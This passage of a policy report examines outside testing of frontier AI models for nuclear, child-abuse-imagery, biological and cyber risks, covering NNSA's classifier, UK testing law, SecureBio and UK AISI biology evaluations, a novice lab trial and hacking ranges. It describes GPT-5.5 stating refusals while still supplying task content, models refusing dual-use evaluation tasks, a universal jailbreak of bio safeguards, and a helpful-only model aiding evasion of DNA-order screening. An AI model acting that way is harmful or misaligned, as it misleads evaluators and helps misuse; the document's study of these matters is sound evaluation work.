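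Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, doubts that there was much to guard against. She has a background in nuclear safety and, according to the institute, considers Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is limited by its training data, so if Claude was not trained on nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier is pointless.

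One reply to Khlaaf is that a would-be weapon maker may not need secrets. The WIRED article notes that much of the information about America's most advanced weapons is top secret, but the original nuclear science is 80 years old. A model trained on the open literature could gather scattered facts, explain them and point out a user's mistakes. Khlaaf's argument works well against the fear that Claude will leak a secret design, but less well against the fear that it will patiently teach a weapon maker. A classifier trained to recognise worrying conversations could help with the second problem even if no secret is involved.

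This still does not show that the classifier reduces the risk by much. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a chatbot cannot supply, and anyone Claude refuses to help can try another company's model. But the classifier may reveal that someone is looking for help even when Claude has nothing useful to tell them. The best evidence on how much Claude could help is what it told NNSA's testers, which neither Khlaaf nor the public can see.

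### The partnership after the Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 Anthropic had a dispute with another part of the US government, the Pentagon, which wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. His post, quoted in Fortune (2026), gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, dates the designation itself to 4 March and notes that it stops the department's contractors from using Claude in their operations.

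NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the Pentagon's designation did not apply to it directly, but Trump's order did. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The quoted statement did not mention the classifier or the red-teaming. Anthropic had also joined the department's Genesis Mission, a programme to bring AI into research at all 17 national laboratories, and Idaho National Laboratory, one of the 17, was trying out Claude for coding, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, found that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude.

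MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that on 27 August a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic over the wider federal restrictions, and that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The California ruling matters more for NNSA because it appears to leave the agency free to work with Anthropic, though it does not require the agency to do so. Some classified work elsewhere in government was also likely to continue despite the dispute. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* cites a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff had approved a deal with the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency with no part in the nuclear project.

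The Energy Department does not appear to have announced the outcome of its review, so it is unclear whether NNSA still tests new Claude models. Anthropic's system cards are only weak evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out shortly before Trump's order, has a short section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear weapons. NNSA may have stopped testing, or Anthropic may have changed what it reports. Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the agency because it already has the indicators and the software, but it would lose the people who could tell it when the indicators were out of date.

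Less is public about other developers. Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that any of them could build a similar safeguard with NNSA, but its announcement names no company that had agreed to do so. Salem notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI, like Anthropic, each won a Pentagon deal worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and that OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Those deals let the military use the models, which is different from having weapons scientists test the models' knowledge. Other developers' models could also reach the government's nuclear specialists through the US centre, which does classified testing and leads an interagency taskforce.

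## Child sexual abuse imagery: permission to test under UK law

The obstacle to outside testing for child sexual abuse imagery is criminal law, because the test itself may be an offence, whereas for nuclear weapons it is classified knowledge. British law forbids making, possessing or distributing such images, and according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the ban already covers images made with AI.

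Assessors who test an image model's safeguards face the greatest legal risk when they find a weakness. Suppose an assessor sends a model 500 requests designed to get past its safeguards. If the model refuses them all, no illegal image exists, but if it complies even once, the assessor may have made an illegal image, now possesses it, and could commit a further offence by sending it to the developer as evidence.

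According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this material, so they cannot find out when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. The problem extends to text, because possessing advice on how to abuse children is also a crime. The legal risk to companies grew on 29 June 2026, when section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force. Under that section, a company commits an offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within their authority. A senior manager who approved an unlawful test could therefore expose the company to prosecution.

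### Testing without making the images

Developers can lawfully run some tests that don't involve generating abuse imagery. They can check whether a filter blocks a written request, stopping the system before it generates an image. They can test separately whether a model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, since a model that does both may be able to combine them. They can also search the training data for known abuse images.

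These methods leave large gaps. A filter test shows which requests get through, but not what the model would then produce. Testing a model on lawful images gives only indirect evidence about unlawful ones, and does not measure how realistic they would be or how much effort an offender would need to make them. Searches of training data rely mostly on hashes, digital fingerprints that identify copies of a known image, so they miss images that nobody has catalogued.

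In 2024 Thorn, an American non-profit that builds tools for detecting child abuse imagery, and All Tech Is Human, another non-profit, published *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a set of common principles that Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Stability AI and others promised to follow. The companies agreed to stress-test their models for the ability to produce such imagery, but only "within the bounds of law", so they did not run the central test, which is to try to generate it.

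### What the UK amendment allows

The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a narrow power to authorise tests of tools suspected of generating abuse images. On 12 November 2025 the government tabled a wider replacement. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the amendment through the House of Lords, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the new power would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026.

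Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State create a defence for people the minister has authorised to test technology. These testers may investigate whether somebody made or adapted a tool to produce prohibited material, or test whether an ordinary tool can produce it. Section 112 lists the offences the defence can cover, including making indecent images of children, possessing them, and adapting a model to generate them. An authorised tester could therefore retrain a model to see how easily an offender might do the same.

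The Act does not limit authorisation to particular types of organisation. When the government announced the change, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child safety charities would be able to test models before release. The memorandum says the minister could also authorise staff in the Home Office or another department. A government body such as UK AISI could therefore take part, although neither document gives it a role.

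Most of the safeguards are still to come. The minister may attach conditions to an authorisation, change those conditions, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulations may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. In the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), ministers promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to help design ways to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. Section 111 contains no rules on these matters. It also doesn't specify who pays for a test, though regulations may charge testers fees to recover the government's costs. Such a fee might matter to a charity, though it would be trivial for a large developer.

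Parliament will have limited oversight. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but the minister can then choose testers and set their conditions without asking Parliament again. The UK government justified this by saying that the technology changes quickly and new testers need to be authorised promptly. If the authorisations were not published, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the testers were independent of the developers.

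### Permission without a duty

Testing under section 111 is optional. A developer need not seek authorisation, invite an authorised tester, publish the result or delay a release because of it. Baroness Kidron and three other peers proposed a stronger amendment to the Bill, which would have required online services, including those offering large language models, to assess the risk that people would use them to create abuse images. Providers already regulated under the Online Safety Act would have had to report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator, within two working days, and to agree steps to reduce it. The amendment would have added a section 46D to the Sexual Offences Act, but the Act as passed stops at 46C.

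A separate power in section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* could lead to a duty, because it lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services by regulation. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) traces this power to the scandal over Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which people used to make sexualised images of women and children. Ofcom admitted it lacked the power to deal with the case. Critics told Yan that the new power lets ministers rewrite much of the Online Safety Act while Parliament can only accept or reject the result. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they put draft regulations before Parliament first.

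Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only allows the minister to create the defence. As of autumn 2026, the government does not appear to have made the necessary regulations or authorised anyone. Until it does, a tester has no more protection than before the announcement.

The new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool for generating abuse images was also not yet in force in late August. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) was therefore premature in reporting that the government had made it illegal to adapt a model for this purpose.

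### What the specialist bodies know

The Internet Watch Foundation, a non-profit that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, employs analysts who can judge whether an image meets the legal definition and how severe it is. Its *Annual Report 2025* records that the Foundation assessed 451,210 reports that year, of which 311,610 contained abuse imagery or led to it. The Foundation also added 317,101 images and videos to its list of hashes, which companies can use to block copies. Its analysts read offenders' forums, where in 2023 they found a guide to making abuse images with a mainstream AI model. A developer's own staff would struggle to gather this knowledge lawfully.

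Thorn's contribution is more technical. Its detection software looks for new abuse images as well as known ones, and Anthropic has named Thorn as a partner in child safety testing. Neither body's work so far includes the direct test that section 111 would permit, in which a tester tries to make a model produce the imagery and records how often the attempts succeed.

The Foundation publishes several counts of AI-made imagery, which are easy to confuse.

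| What the Foundation counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse imagery | 2024 | 193 |
| Reports containing realistic AI-made abuse imagery | 2025 | 491 |
| AI-made images and videos | 2025 | 8,029 |
| AI-made videos only | 2025 | 3,443 |
| AI-made still images only | January to June 2026 | 6,310 |

The first two figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). They are much lower than the others because they count reports, and one report can contain many images. The latest figure, 6,310, covers photorealistic still images that met the legal definition. Free Press Journal compares it with just over 4,500 in the whole of 2025, a rise of about 40% in half the time.

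But 2025 was a low year for still images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that the combined total for images and videos was 14% higher in 2025 than in 2024, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. Almost all of those were stills, because the Foundation found only about 13 AI-made videos that year. Still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while videos soared. Even so, the 2026 figure is a sharp rise, since it reached about 90% of the 2024 total in six months.

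Metro's *AI-kinderporno wordt een steeds groter probleem* (2026), a Dutch news report, states that girls appeared in 98% of the 2026 images and that most of the children looked between 7 and 13. By Metro's figures, the least severe legal category, which includes nudity and sexualised poses, grew from 62% of images in 2025 to 88% in 2026, although the article reports that severity is rising. The most severe category, which includes rape and sexual torture, contained 350 images.

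All these counts depend on what analysts find and examine, so they are not estimates of how much imagery exists. They also do not show the number of victims, because some creators make large sets of images of the same child, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. Children can also report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. It received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

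The most useful missing information for deciding what to test is how many images came from each model and whether offenders had altered the model. Testing before release could prevent a good deal of harm if most images came from popular services with weak safeguards, but much less if most came from models that offenders had retrained.

### The position in the United States

American testers face a similar problem. Federal law bans producing, possessing and distributing child sexual abuse imagery, including computer-made images that look like a real child or are altered pictures of one. Someone who possesses fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, but this defence does not cover producing images and would help little in a test with hundreds of prompts.

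The law on wholly synthetic images is less settled. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on virtual imagery that involved no real child and was not obscene. The ruling offers testers little protection, because they cannot be sure in advance that a model's output will not resemble a real child or count as obscene.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology law researcher at Stanford, has argued that Congress should protect good-faith testers with a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from liability if they meet set conditions. As of 2025, US federal law had no safe harbour for this kind of test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed one in which developers promise not to sue outside researchers or suspend their accounts. Such promises would help researchers with many kinds of testing,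 but a company cannot exempt them from criminal law.

The British defence will not solve the problem for American developers either, because it covers only British offences. An authorised tester in London who found a weakness in an American company's model might have to report it using only scores and written descriptions, because sending the images could put the company's staff at risk under American law.

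### Objections to voluntary testing

Critics of a voluntary scheme point out that the people who make the worst tools will never submit them for testing. Offenders train ordinary models on abuse imagery or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The UK government cites an anonymous web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

The government's answer is to prosecute them under the new offence, which carries up to five years in prison. Authorised testing could still help, because section 111 does not require the maker's consent for a test. A tester could examine a suspicious model found online, and the results could help investigators show what the model was for.

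The objection has more force against a careless company than a criminal one. A developer that expects to fail can decline to be tested. But with permission in place, developers can at least no longer claim that the law prevents them from looking, and a careful company could start testing straight away. The Foundation wants more than permission, and its head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, backed calls for binding legislation that would require companies to build safer models.

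Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, present a harder problem because a model that passes every test can become dangerous soon afterwards if someone removes its safeguards or trains it on abuse images. The best response is to test an altered model too. Before release, assessors could retrain a copy and measure how much data, money and skill it takes to make it produce abuse imagery, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If it takes very little, the developer could clean the training data further or keep the weights private.

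Such a test can only estimate what offenders will manage to do, and the developer cannot recall the weights once people have copied them. The test is most useful if the developer must act on the result before release, which UK law does not yet require. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed among the gaps in the UK's approach to AI both safety evidence before release and stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed.

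## Biological weapons: SecureBio, laboratory trials and the institutes

Outsiders can test models more freely for help with biological weapons than for nuclear secrets or child abuse imagery. Most of the relevant biology is published, and researchers who study diseases or make vaccines use many of the same methods. But this openness makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that explains a laboratory method correctly may only be repeating a textbook. Specialists have to judge whether the model gives a person meaningful help beyond what search engines, manuals and videos already offer.

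This extra help, or uplift, depends on the person as well as the model. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may be unable to use good advice, while an experienced virologist may need help with only one difficult step. Findings about novices are therefore weak evidence of how much a model would help experts.

### What each kind of test can show

Assessors build up the evidence in stages, from written questions to work at a laboratory bench.

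| Kind of test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Whether the model answers practical questions as well as specialists do | Whether a beginner would know what to ask or could act on the answer |
| Planning tasks | Whether the model, or a person using it, can write a workable procedure or complete a design on a computer | Whether that person could carry it out |
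| Open-ended probing by experts | How the model handles follow-up questions and borderline requests, and where it makes mistakes | Whether other experts would reach the same judgement |
| Laboratory trials | Whether people with the model get further in practice than people without it | How newer models would do, and how people would fare with dangerous materials, which a trial cannot use |

The later stages are more realistic, but they cost more and take longer. Failure at an early stage is more informative than success, because a model that cannot answer the questions probably won't help anyone much, while one that answers them all might still be of little use to a beginner. As models improved, questions beyond their ability became rare, and assessors had to rely more on the later stages. In *2025 in Review* (2026), SecureBio describes moving from testing whether a model knows biology to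 testing whether it meaningfully increases someone's ability to do harm.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an American organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. Textbooks rarely teach this skill, and virologists usually learn it from colleagues.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the test was made. SecureBio recruited virologists by email and at a scientific conference. All had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Of these, 68 wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts then reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who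 had written them. People without the expertise tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and SecureBio removed those they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 of them with images. SecureBio also excluded general laboratory methods and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

The web-search check builds a comparison with existing sources into the test, so a model that answers a VCT question correctly has supplied something that a non-expert could not readily find online.

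For a human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in their declared specialities. It then compared each model with each expert on the questions that expert had answered.

| | Year of result | Score | Share of experts outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 2025 | 22.1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 2025 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
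| o3 | 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (pre-release version) | 2026 | About 54% | 100% |

SecureBio calculated that the first model to beat the median expert on the VCT was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, but nobody knew this at the time because the test did not yet exist. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored three-quarters of the virologists on the VCT, although without tools it had scored well below experts on most of US AISI's biology questions. Whether a model is above or below "expert level" in biology therefore depends heavily on the choice of questions.

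Surprisingly, experts scored only 22.1% in their own fields. SecureBio's explanation is that each answer represents agreement among several virologists, and one virologist working alone often disagrees with it. Models are trained on so much of the field's writing that they are good at predicting what specialists would agree on. The format is also demanding because SecureBio's multiple-response tests require the model to select every correct option. In a real laboratory, a virologist who was stuck would ask a colleague, so the baseline probably understates how well a research group would do.

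One objection to the VCT is that only someone who already knows a lot of virology could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that beginners can use tutorials, manuals and the models themselves to reach the point where they get stuck, which is where the VCT's questions begin. That is plausible, but a written test cannot show that beginners can get that far.

The VCT is also becoming less useful for telling models apart. By 2026 the leading models outscored every virologist who had taken it, and SecureBio had already noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the official answer. When no human expert does better than the model, it is hard to know whether the model or the official answer is right. The two-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is poor evidence that the newer model is more dangerous.

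VCT scores from different developers also may not be comparable, because they can be based on different sets of questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for only the text questions in a 279-question version of the VCT. By its count, 172 of those questions need images, which leaves 107, whereas SecureBio's 322-question version had 101 without images. Experts scored 21.1% on the text questions.

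SecureBio has since built harder and more specific tests. One covers laboratory work on the pathogens that a panel of experts considered most open to misuse, and GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on it. Another, World-Class Bio, has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on that test, about nine points higher than GPT-5.5. SecureBio also runs a public dashboard that tracks such scores for models from nine companies over more than three years, partly to detect when a test has become too easy.

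### Testing models with and without refusals

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, far less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hazardous biology requests, but the model still had its trained refusals.

Those refusals hardly affected the knowledge tests, but they limited what SecureBio could learn from testing the model as an agent. One of these agent tests consists of nine tasks in a protein-design workflow that is dual-use, meaning it could serve either medicine or a weapon. GPT-5.5 refused so many tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. Refusals also distort comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on dangerous pathogens, so its high score on the remainder came from a small and possibly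 unrepresentative sample.

SecureBio also found that GPT-5.5 would sometimes decline a request, suggest a safer alternative, and then include much of what the original task required. On one task it stated a refusal in every run and still earned marks, so an assessor who only counted refusals would have overestimated the safeguards.

Three SecureBio biologists, with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, then spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two versions. The models tended to discuss concepts and withhold practical detail. The biologists thought this would probably limit the help a novice could get, but that an experienced person might still benefit from advice on where the hard problems lay and which design tools to use. They could not assess the models' knowledge of some areas of virology because the models kept refusing to answer. SecureBio did not systematically try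 to jailbreak them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026, SecureBio also received a helpful-only version, which its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree". This version and the one meant for release differed most clearly in a test of whether a model could help someone get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on their orders. The version meant for release refused outright, while the helpful-only version scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested. But the approach it used was already known, and a malicious person would find it inconvenient in practice.

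SecureBio's staff also questioned the helpful-only version by hand. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help with dual-use work, although a person still had to supply judgement and perspective that the model lacked. This is a stronger finding than SecureBio could reach about GPT-5.5, but it rests on the opinion of a few specialists, who did not measure how much faster or better a scientist worked with the model.

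### SecureBio's terms

SecureBio has published the rules it follows in these assessments. It asks for model versions without safety filters or safety training, chooses its own methods, and says in its public report if it thinks its access was inadequate. It asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others. Payment never depends on the result. SecureBio's summary of the Sol assessment does not mention whether OpenAI paid.

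SecureBio tries to prevent developers from training models to pass its tests by keeping some questions entirely to itself and comparing scores on these with scores on the ones it shares. It gives developers overall scores rather than results for each question. It omits from its public reports anything that could help someone cause harm, after consulting academics, civil society groups and governments where necessary.

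Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can ask it to remove confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published sample contract terms, which require an assessor to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. SecureBio did publish its GPT-5.5 report, including the embarrassing finding that some refusals contained answers. The two sets of terms have apparently not yet openly conflicted, so it is unclear which would prevail.

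### What the UK institute found

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* publicly describes biology testing, which the institute had left out of the 2024 joint reports. The account also covers chemistry and includes models released up to October 2025. It describes trends and does not compare particular models or developers, so readers cannot use it to judge any one release.

UK AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one for chemistry and one for biology. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology ones. Models first beat the experts' biology score in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models scored about 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61% of the marks. On questions about experiments that had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Models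 did not beat the experts on questions with photographs until mid-2025.

These results agree with SecureBio's, which is useful because the two organisations wrote their questions separately. But UK AISI mostly used other language models to mark the answers, and it acknowledges that checking this marking is still a large part of its work.

For planning tasks, UK AISI asked models to write complete laboratory procedures, which language models scored from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant that the procedure lacked something essential and would fail. Models first produced workable procedures in late 2024. UK AISI then had some of them carried out in a laboratory to check the scores, because a procedure can look convincing on paper and still fail.

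UK AISI also ran an uplift study in which people without a scientific background wrote a procedure for a virology task. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable one (margin of error 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, these odds would mean that about 34% of the other group did, not 47%. UK AISI does not give the two success rates, so the number of people who benefited is unclear, but the result is still clear evidence of uplift in planning.

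The report covers practical work in less detail. In unpublished studies, UK AISI found that novices with a language model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no results for novices without a model. The link with heavier use does not show that the model caused the success, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. A trial that randomly assigns people to groups can separate the effect of the model from the effect of persistence.

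### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trial, which the researchers call the largest and longest of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models.

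From June to August 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used harmless materials and were kept separate so that they never added up to anything dangerous. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how to do it. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

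The main outcome was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

The AI group did better on some other measures. Some 68.8% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

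Because so few people had finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed without AI, the estimate implies that 28% would succeed with it, but anything from 15% to 52% is compatible with the data. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because the researchers chose it after the trial.

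### Why the trial does not settle the matter

Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer than expected succeeded in both groups, so the trial was too small to detect a difference reliably. They calculated that if AI had truly doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few completions would have detected it only about 36% of the time. The trial's failure to find a difference is therefore not good evidence that none exists.

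The result still shows a gap between tests and practice. The AI group had o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the VCT, but many participants could not turn its advice into results. Models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose genetic sequences and materials, and beginners would have struggled to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show physical technique. The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although most VCT questions depend on one. Unlike UK AISI, Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better, at least at growing cells.

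In some ways the trial was harder than a real attempt would be, because participants had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions or ask another person for help. In other ways it was easier, because they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not need to obtain materials, and never had to join the steps together. The trial covered only novices working alone, so it provides no estimate for trained biologists or teams.

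The results may also not hold for later models. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, with about two weeks left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, Anthropic was releasing Claude Opus 4.6. Later models may make fewer mistakes with sequences, and people are getting more practised at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

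Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial, and one of the two senior authors also works at METR. The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it. The Forum's member companies would welcome a finding that their models give little help. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised publication, and staff from six AI companies helped with the trial's design and operations.

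Several precautions reduce the risk of bias. The researchers registered their main question in advance and wrote the analysis before learning who was in which group. They lowered the standard for success in one task after the trial ended, but before they knew the group assignments. The funders advised on the design but did not control it. This arrangement is more independent than a developer testing its own model, and the trial might not have happened without the industry's money. A publicly funded repeat with newer models would still be useful.

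### How OpenAI decided on a "High" rating

Developers cannot wait for a trial of this length before each release. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" capability threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having reached this threshold. *Risky Business*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, praises the company for not waiting for definitive evidence.

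The evidence came mainly from OpenAI's own tests under the framework. Outside specialists added the panel exercise with a helpful-only model. OpenAI used this exercise to challenge its internal claims about how much the model would help a novice, so the biologists on the panel were predicting how a novice would do. The later trial is a reason to treat such predictions with caution. Hong and colleagues report that far fewer novices succeeded than experts and skilled forecasters had expected.

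OpenAI also names SecureBio's VCT among the independent tests that supplement its own, but does not link a VCT score to its rating of ChatGPT agent. It mentions its work with UK AISI and the US centre without explaining what either contributed to this decision. The institutes may have sent findings privately. According to the public record, OpenAI weighed the evidence and chose the rating, with input from the biologists.

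Anthropic has also used outside specialists to build its tests. A third-party digest of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, on a page titled *SecureBio*, lists long virology tasks that SecureBio developed with the contractors Deloitte and Signature Science. This is supplementation in the Frontier Model Forum's sense, and it does not by itself give the outsiders a say in the developer's conclusions.

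Rating a model "High" on uncertain evidence is reasonable because wrongly rating a dangerous model below the threshold could lead to enormous harm, whereas wrongly rating a harmless one "High" means that OpenAI spends money on safeguards and inconveniences some biologists. But the rating has become less informative as models have improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" in biology and chemistry, including Luna, the cheapest. Once every new model is over the threshold, it is more useful for outsiders to test whether the safeguards work.

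SecureBio tests biosecurity safeguards with BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts that experts have sorted into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that the model correctly answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse more than 90%, and these refusal rates vary by more than 90 percentage points across the 52 models SecureBio has tested. OpenAI had described the safeguards for the GPT-5.6 launch as its most robust yet. Part of the shortfall may be deliberate, because the first users were trusted organisations and, according to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, some high-risk prompts are suitable for verified researchers but not for the public. SecureBio's summary does not separate these prompts from the other high-risk ones.

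BioTIER tests how AI systems respond to direct requests, without any attempt to get around their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested such attempts, and it found a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested. An expert using a publicly known weakness got past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes. Getting past those of another system, released six months later, took more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer. It found much less progress in open-weight models, whose safeguards users can cheaply remove.

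## Cyber attack: the tests of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3

Tests of hacking can be more realistic than tests of biology, because researchers can build a computer network and let a model attack it, but they cannot give a novice a dangerous virus to see how far a model helps. Assessors can also repeat hacking tests cheaply. The main difficulty in 2026 was that models kept solving the tests, so UK AISI had to keep building harder ones.

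### From single puzzles to simulated networks

Most of the hacking challenges in the 2024 joint tests were capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, behind a weakness in a system, and a model passes if it produces the flag. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, UK AISI has a suite of 95 such narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography, reverse-engineering programs and finding flaws in websites.

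Models have moved up these levels quickly. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government press release from December 2025, reported success rates on apprentice-level tasks of under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

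Each of these tasks tests a single skill. Someone attacking a company has to find their way around its network, move from machine to machine and keep a plan going for hours or days. UK AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. Taking full control of it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes the institute thanking SpecterOps, an American security company, for its expertise in designing and building the ranges.

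A model gets two scores on a range: the number of runs in which it reaches the end and the average number of steps it completes. The second score counts partial progress, so it can show a difference between two models that both fail to finish.

The Last Ones is easier than a real target in several ways. Its designers built in a route to the end, and the model starts with access to the network. The range has no security staff looking for intruders and no defensive software. A model is not penalised for setting off alarms, so it can make repeated attempts that might get a real intruder caught.

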